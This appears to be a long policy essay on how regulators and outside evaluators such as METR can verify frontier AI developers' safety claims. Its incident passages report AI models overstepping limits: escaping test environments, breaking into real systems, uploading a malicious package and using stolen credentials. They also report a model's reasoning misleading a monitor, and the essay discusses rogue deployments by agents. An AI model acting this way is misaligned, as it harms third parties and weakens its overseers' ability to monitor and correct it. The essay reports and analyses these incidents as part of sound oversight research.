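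Kwon and Casper mainly argue that oversight of internal models is circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information and checks compliance. But whether a law covers an internal model depends on facts such as the computing power used to train it, what it can do and what the staff use it for, and the regulator can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

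The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. According to Kwon and Casper, a company could violate the act for years with a highly capable internal model, and nobody would find out until an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

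Regulators can identify frontier AI companies more easily than the models those companies run internally. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator could list most of them without special powers. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to register. But the registration form covers a company's names, offices, owners and contacts, not its internal models. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at the plants, where they can see monitoring data as it comes in.

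### Why silence might give a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that good companies will disclose their quality even if no law requires it. If sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers can also learn from the sellers that stay silent.

Suppose five developers have models of quality 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Buyers know the five levels but not which developer has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, every model sells for the average, 6. The developers at 10 and 8 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent developer has a model at 6, 4 or 2, and they offer the average of those, 4. The developer at 6 therefore gains by disclosing. That leaves 4 and 2, with an average of 3, so the developer at 4 discloses too. Buyers then know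 that the last developer's model has quality 2, even if it stays silent.

Economists call this process unravelling. A regulator might try to use it by asking every developer for evidence and assuming the worst of any that refused. The argument depends on four conditions: buyers can check what sellers disclose, disclosing is cheap, buyers know that the seller has the information, and buyers understand it.

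Restaurant hygiene grades are easy to trust because an inspector has visited the kitchen. Research cited in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that displaying these grades prominently improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. A buyer of an AI model can repeat a published benchmark if the model has been released, but can't check what the developer says about its training data, its discarded test results or a model that only its staff can use. A developer can also mislead without lying, by publishing only the benchmarks on which its model does well.

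The main drawback of disclosure is the sensitive information it can reveal, rather than the paperwork. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's split of computing power between internal and public models could reveal its research strategy. Disclosing a large shift towards internal use could also lead rivals to speed up their own work, and details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them.

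In the example, suppose disclosure costs 2.5. The developers at 10 and 8 still disclose. The developer at 6 would be left with 3.5 if it disclosed, but it can get 4 by staying silent along with the two below it. If the minimum quality standard is 5, only one of the three silent models meets it, and the regulator can't tell from their silence which one.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator does a developer much less harm than publication. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. They concede that a regulator may still object to what it learns, which is a real drawback for the developer but also the purpose of telling a regulator.

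The problem is harder when developers may not know their own models' quality. Suppose a model is equally likely to be at any of the five levels, disclosure is free, and each developer has only a 50% chance of knowing its model's level. Buyers can't assume that a silent developer's model is at the lowest level, because the developer may not know the level. They would estimate the model's quality at about 5.1, so developers that know their models are at 4 or 2 would stay silent, and buyers would expect those models to be slightly above a standard of 5.

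An episode in July 2026 shows both the strength of the argument and this weakness. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and published its three incidents on 30 July. OpenAI's disclosure had evidently put some pressure on Anthropic. But if a third developer had published nothing that summer, outsiders could not have told whether it had no incidents, had hidden some or had never searched.

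Unravelling also assumes that buyers will pay for the quality being disclosed. Someone who wants help with programming gains almost nothing from better filters against biological weapons, so a developer may gain little by proving that its filters work. In practice, unravelling has been incomplete. New York's legislators found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information.

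### What people do with a quality label

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people can use disclosures about AI. Participants completed three kinds of task that required yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of these systems were "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones.

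A system's quality had two parts, its accuracy and the quality of its data, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The researchers varied the share of lemons (low, medium or high) and whether participants saw no information or only the accuracy score, which made six conditions. In a seventh, participants faced the high share of lemons and saw both scores. Each participant experienced only one condition.

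Without information, participants used AI too little when low-quality systems (lemons) were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often they used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The improvement was smaller when lemons were most common, which is when buyers most need protection.

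Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. On average, they did no better than people who saw only the accuracy score in a market with few lemons.

The results support simple, compulsory labels for customers. They apply less well to frontier developers, because in the study every score was true and every system had one. Real developers can choose which scores to publish, and nobody has a pair of numbers that sums up the quality of a frontier model. A regulator also has experts who can interpret more than two numbers. But it could make the same mistake as the fully informed participants and turn down systems that are good enough, especially if the public blames it for systems it wrongly passes and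 never hears about those it wrongly fails.

### What the disclosure laws collect

Lawmakers have required disclosure rather than waiting for developers to volunteer it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act impose nearly the same disclosure duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers that sign it can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

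| Disclosure | Who receives it | What it contains about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | The public | A description of procedures |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | The public | Product details, plus summaries of risk assessments and results from large developers |
| Summary of internal-use risks (California, New York) | The regulator | The developer's conclusions, without the data |
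| Safety and Security Framework (EU) | The regulator | A general description of procedures |
| Model Report (EU) | The regulator | Detailed test results and capabilities, for models on the market |
| Incident reports (all three) | The regulator | Evidence of serious failures after they happen |

The American safety frameworks describe procedures. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators, but it chooses the thresholds itself. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow its own framework, though violations are harder to detect when the framework's promises are vague.

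Transparency reports contain a little more evidence. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, every frontier developer must publish facts such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. None of these measures quality, but large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's version also requires them to summarise the results and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

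A summary of test results is incomplete evidence of quality. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition would not normally cover a model that often gives individual patients bad medical advice. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details. And New York lets them publish the report at the same time as the model, so no one can act on it before the release.

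Developers send the regulator confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses. The American laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. The regulator also receives only summaries, without the test data or incident logs it would need to check them. Models also change quickly between summaries, since at the recent pace the length of task they can finish grows by nearly 80% in three months.

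Developers could supply much firmer evidence about their internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions with specific answers: what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, whether models work unsupervised for minutes or days, and whether the developer has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. They criticize SB 53 and the European code for not specifying what developers should disclose about models used internally.

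Europe's Model Reports come closest to evidence of quality, since they contain detailed test results and go directly to regulators. Developers also have to describe how they have used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The reporting duty begins when a developer places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly receive the Safety and Security Framework. Kwon and Casper argue that a model built into a working internal system may legally be on the market, but this reading is untested.

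Developers must update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, and they largely judge for themselves which changes are material. A company that retrains a model a little every week could honestly consider each change too small to report, even if the changes together made the model far more capable.

This evidence is of little use to regulators if developers can misrepresent it without much risk. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. Reputational damage might deter such a company more than the fine, but only if someone discovered the misrepresentation.

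California relies partly on employees to reveal when developers' disclosures are false. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report their concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. Protected employees can expose a lie, but they still have to recognise the problem and be willing to risk their careers.

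The first version of New York's RAISE Act went beyond disclosure by barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this requirement. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that version with one built around disclosure.

### Trusting first and verifying later

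SB 53's defenders can reply that it was never meant to certify individual models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes its purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

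Even a description of procedures lets a regulator compare developers, notice when one drops a safeguard that the others keep, and learn which tests a future standard might require. A published framework also gives employees and outside evaluators something definite to compare with what the company does.

Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about verification than Kwon and Casper, who found no mechanism in SB 53 or the RAISE Act for checking whether a developer's summaries are accurate. The difference is partly one of timing, since the Carnegie report is a guide to implementing such laws. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the state's legislation relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

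### What the developer has not found out

Even full disclosure would tell a regulator only what the developer knows. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies could disclose their uncertainty, but they did not know whether the models would give that help.

Anthropic's search for unauthorised access shows how much a developer can overlook in its own records. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six runs, which made up three incidents. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security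 company's database. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew this was untrue.

The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. One transcript showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January.

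Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that catches 47% of such incidents still has a 5% chance of catching all four of the known ones. Anthropic also designed this search after finding those four, which all came from the same partner's cybersecurity tests, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. A model's reasoning could also mislead the reviewer, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors about the Mythos 5 incident.

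A government inspector with full access would have struggled to do better by reading transcripts at random. The inspector would have had to read about 55,000 of the original 141,006 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six bad runs, and would still have missed the January incident, because its transcript was not in that collection.

A developer can also find an incident without understanding it. In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned and had acted recklessly, interpreting evidence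 in ways that justified continuing. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Both problems affect incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Anthropic took more than a month to revise its first explanation. New York allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, but doesn't require them to.

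The four incidents do not seem to meet New York's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Yet a regulator deciding whether to approve Mythos 5 would have wanted to know about its attack.

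Even if the January incident had been serious enough to count, the 72-hour reporting period would not have begun until Anthropic learned of it in August. A developer that searched less thoroughly might never have found anything to report. New York requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't specify how much of their records they must search. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing its records for an outsider.

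## How much do outside evaluators learn when developers let them in?

METR, an outside evaluator, spent much of 2026 examining Anthropic's claims about its own models. In the spring it worked mainly from Anthropic's written reports, but by the autumn it was studying internal data and interviewing staff. Its reviews show how its judgement changed as it saw more, although the models and the questions also changed.

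### What each kind of access can support

Most outside assessments still rely on public documents and products anyone can use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider these useful but insufficient, because outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Deeper access usually depends on a private contract, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

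| What the evaluator can see | What it can judge | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer's published argument holds together | Results the developer left out |
| The finished model, as customers get it | Faults and abilities that testers can bring out | Filters that hide abilities |
| The model without filters, plus its full written reasoning | What the model attempts, and the reasons it gives | A model that recognises the test |
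| The developer's unredacted risk report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | The developer's choice of evidence |
| Internal data and interviews with staff | Whether the report agrees with the company's records | Gaps in the records, and requests the developer refuses |
| Continuing access like an employee's | How models and decisions develop over time | Deliberate concealment |

An evaluator can have one of these without the ones above it. METR, for example, has read confidential data about models it never had a chance to run.

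Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to trust the company's statements. At Level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. They recommend this level as the baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

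A regulator that relied on a Level 1 or Level 2 audit would be assuming that the company's information is accurate. Such an audit may be enough to justify a refusal, since a developer has little reason to invent evidence against its own model, but it is weaker support for an approval.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions end.

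Timing also matters because, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be hired for the deeper evaluation it recommends. But the argument is sound, because testing the finished model can't stop an earlier version from doing damage inside the company.

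### Checking the developer's argument

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed whether the model's own misaligned actions could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other confidential material. METR also used its own time-horizon measurement of the model and preliminary results from tests it had not released.

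METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more.

METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a sensible reason for confidence, but a regulator enforcing a minimum quality standard has to decide before release, when no such record exists.

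The next review was more critical of Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

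METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report but rejected much of the argument for it. With only the evidence in that report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

A regulator that recorded only the verdict would miss the difference. If a developer has to prove that its model meets the standard, METR's finding means Anthropic had not proved this, even though the model was probably safe in this respect.

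Anthropic revised both reports after METR commented on them. METR published separate reviews of the originals and the revisions, and advised readers to use the earlier ones. These preserve a record of what Anthropic submitted before METR corrected it, which helps readers judge how far to trust the company's next report.

### Four companies and a quiet way out

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models and to combine the results into a public overview of the industry. The first Frontier Risk Report followed in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. The companies gave METR access to models and to the models' full written reasoning.

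METR examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR left out the risk that models might undermine human control indirectly.

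This conclusion is more informative than "very low" because it distinguishes between what the agents could probably have started and what they could have sustained. It also depends on a limit to their abilities, which were growing quickly.

A company could leave the exercise without public notice, which probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. But if a fifth company had joined, seen an unflattering draft and left, the public could not have distinguished it from a company that never took part. The published findings could then have made the industry look safer than it was.

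### Low risk for a reason that may not last

On 20 October, METR published a review of how Anthropic's August Risk Report dealt with misalignment. METR used the internal version of the report but did not conduct a wider investigation of its own. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

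METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to their safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities give no reason to expect that a more capable version would be safe, whereas good alignment might keep it safe. A regulator that approved a model on this evidence would therefore have to reconsider with each significant improvement, including those that come from better tools instead of a new model.

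### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's deepest investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models.

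Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although it could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR could therefore check Anthropic's claims against the company's records, but could not verify those records by testing the models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed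 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Access to figures for unreleased models makes it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also learned when Anthropic had given most of its staff access to each unreleased model, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

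The factor of two matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, described earlier, concerns whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

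METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A regulator could use the confidence interval to estimate roughly how likely it is that the pace had doubled. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 37% if the curve is centred on 1.9, and about 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. Both figures are too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores and not the choice of analysis. But a regulator that acted on any chance above 10%, as in the earlier example where a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false fail, would treat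 the threshold as crossed. A regulator that needed the doubling to be more likely than not could not decide, because the two estimates fall on either side of 50%.

### What the public could not see

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether findings depended on it. METR explains at the start of the report that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

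Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and it is also a safety argument, since helping every competitor accelerate would add to the danger being evaluated. But outsiders often need the same evidence that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research. That analysis could help competitors, but it could also help a government estimate how soon progress might speed up again.

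Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together, so publishing all of it would have let others join the debate but might not have settled it.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, but Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she cited commercial sensitivity, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the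 material, but argued that Anthropic could still disclose it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk of helping competitors is a reason to keep the evidence from them, but they would not see a public body's confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. White did not explain in the letter why a confidential copy would be unsafe. In the terms used for the painted bedroom, METR could at least partly observe the pace of Anthropic's research but could not give Parliament a way to verify it.

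### Did seeing more change METR's mind?

METR called the risk of catastrophe low or very low in each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports. More access did not overturn that verdict or steadily increase METR's confidence. The October review was more doubtful about alignment than the March one, and in November the team still disagreed about the rate of progress.

Differences between the models could explain much of this. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 in March and considerably more capable models in the autumn, so it would have had more reason to worry in the autumn even with the same access. The reviews also covered different questions. Comparing them can't show what METR would have concluded about the same model at two levels of access.

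The two versions of the August report allow a fairer comparison because they describe the same models at the same time. The public version reported that Anthropic was below a factor of two. METR read the private version and concluded that Anthropic might well be above it. Deeper access changed the assessment of whether Anthropic had passed the threshold, but not the broad verdict of "low risk". A regulator enforcing a minimum standard would care more about the threshold.

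Access also let METR test the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, and METR repeatedly found that the reasoning was weaker than the conclusion. But outsiders had to take more on trust. Anyone with enough money and skill could repeat METR's public benchmark measurements from the spring, but by November the most informative evidence was in records that only Anthropic and a few METR staff had seen.

### Evaluators with desks

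In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to start without waiting for its competitors.

The first arrangement began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR staff with workspace and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive information. These terms resemble those of the November assessment, so they protect METR's right to state its conclusions better than its ability to publish the supporting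 evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It also says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and in how tests go wrong, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

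Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

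The fear has some basis, because METR (2026) disclosed in August that its own systems had been attacked twice. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through a part of the system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. Working on Anthropic's equipment reduces this risk but also gives Anthropic more control over what the evaluators can take away and study.

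A ban on working at two developers at once would also have a drawback, because an evaluator who has seen how several companies handle the same problem can recognise when one of them is unusually careless. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower protection, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

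OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Without a common standard, companies can use the term "embedded evaluation" for very different levels of access.

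### Are they anything like bank examiners?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Amodei's comparison of METR to bank examiners is so misleading that it undermines real oversight. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't turn them away, whereas METR is a nonprofit that works at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges objects that METR lacks independence and authority and is too small.

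METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's financial links to developers are less direct. It refuses cash from them but accepts tokens that would cost it millions of dollars to buy. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

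These ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors, but the published record gives some evidence that they haven't biased its conclusions. METR publicly called one of Anthropic's reports inadequate, said it would probably have rejected another on the evidence Anthropic presented, and disclosed that the company had redacted most of its best evidence. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. But readers can't see whether METR was milder in private or avoided certain questions, and suspicion of bias is harmful even if it is unfounded, because so much depends on trust.

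Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also be hard, because people who can evaluate a frontier model usually learned how by working at a developer or alongside its researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between companies and audit firms. These rules would limit conflicts of interest without excluding most of the experts.

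The second objection is that there are too few outside evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment shows that two or three people can make real progress on one well-defined question in eleven weeks, but monitoring an entire company is a much larger task. If each of the six embedded evaluators read 100 transcripts a day, they would need more than 2,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched for security incidents. They have to rely on software and AI models to choose what they read, and Anthropic built much of that software.

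Anthropic is responding by bringing in more evaluators, including SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That would deal with the shortage of staff, but it may make the first problem worse, because a consultancy that spends a billion dollars preparing to evaluate AI developers needs those developers to keep inviting it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

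The third objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, may be the most serious for a minimum quality standard, though Gyges gives it the least weight. An evaluator whose access can be revoked has to consider whether each criticism will end that access. It also can't compel the company to answer a question or stop a release.

Anthropic would probably lose a lot of public trust if it dismissed METR while the arrangement is new and journalists are following it, so the threat of dismissal is weaker than it looks. Public trust would be less of a deterrent if the company gradually refused more requests each month or chose a more agreeable evaluator when a contract ended, because the public would be much less likely to notice. METR's right to disclose redactions helps, and a similar right to publish every refused request would help more.

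The comparison with banks is also less encouraging than it seems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had legal authority and good access, and had found many of the problems, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

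*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on what changes when an audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor, though the evidence comes from factory pollution rather than AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor that reported bad news risked losing a customer.

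The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly selected 233 factories for a new auditing system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so factories no longer had any say in who audited them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers returned to a random sample of sites to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

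Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. At least 52 in every 100 factories were therefore passed wrongly, which means that more than half of the passing reports were false. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, as we would expect if auditors had invented them.

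Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Those who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, their pay and how their work was checked, all at roughly the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that when companies pick and pay their own auditors, the reports can be nearly worthless, even though the law requires them and the quantity they report is easy to measure.

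METR takes no fee, so unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old system, it has no payment to lose. But the developer still chose it, as firms chose those auditors, and an evaluator that cares more about access than money can still feel pressure to be agreeable. Accenture is closer to the Gujarat auditors' position because it has a business to build.

Random assignment would be hard to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a supply of firms that could measure chimney emissions. There are only a few frontier developers, and perhaps as few evaluators able to assess them, so a lottery would keep producing the same pairs. A new evaluator would also need weeks to learn how a company works. A public body could instead choose evaluators from a short list and rotate them every few years. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, without discarding everything the last team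 learned. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms for the same purpose, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States.

Repeat checks carry over more easily, although they would work differently for AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, so two careful, honest teams could reach different answers. A second team could still read the same records, look for miscounted survey answers and judge whether the conclusion was reasonable. At present, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do this for the redacted evidence. A regulator could have a few cleared experts repeat part of each assessment without publishing anything. An evaluator that knew about the check would have a reason to be careful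 that did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

Developers will respond as the factories did only if somebody can act on the evaluators' reports. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, so a truthful reading had consequences, above all for the worst polluters. Embedded evaluators can embarrass a developer, but they can't block its model's release. Even a government's own testers may need the developer's invitation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

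## What can governments test, demand and forbid today?

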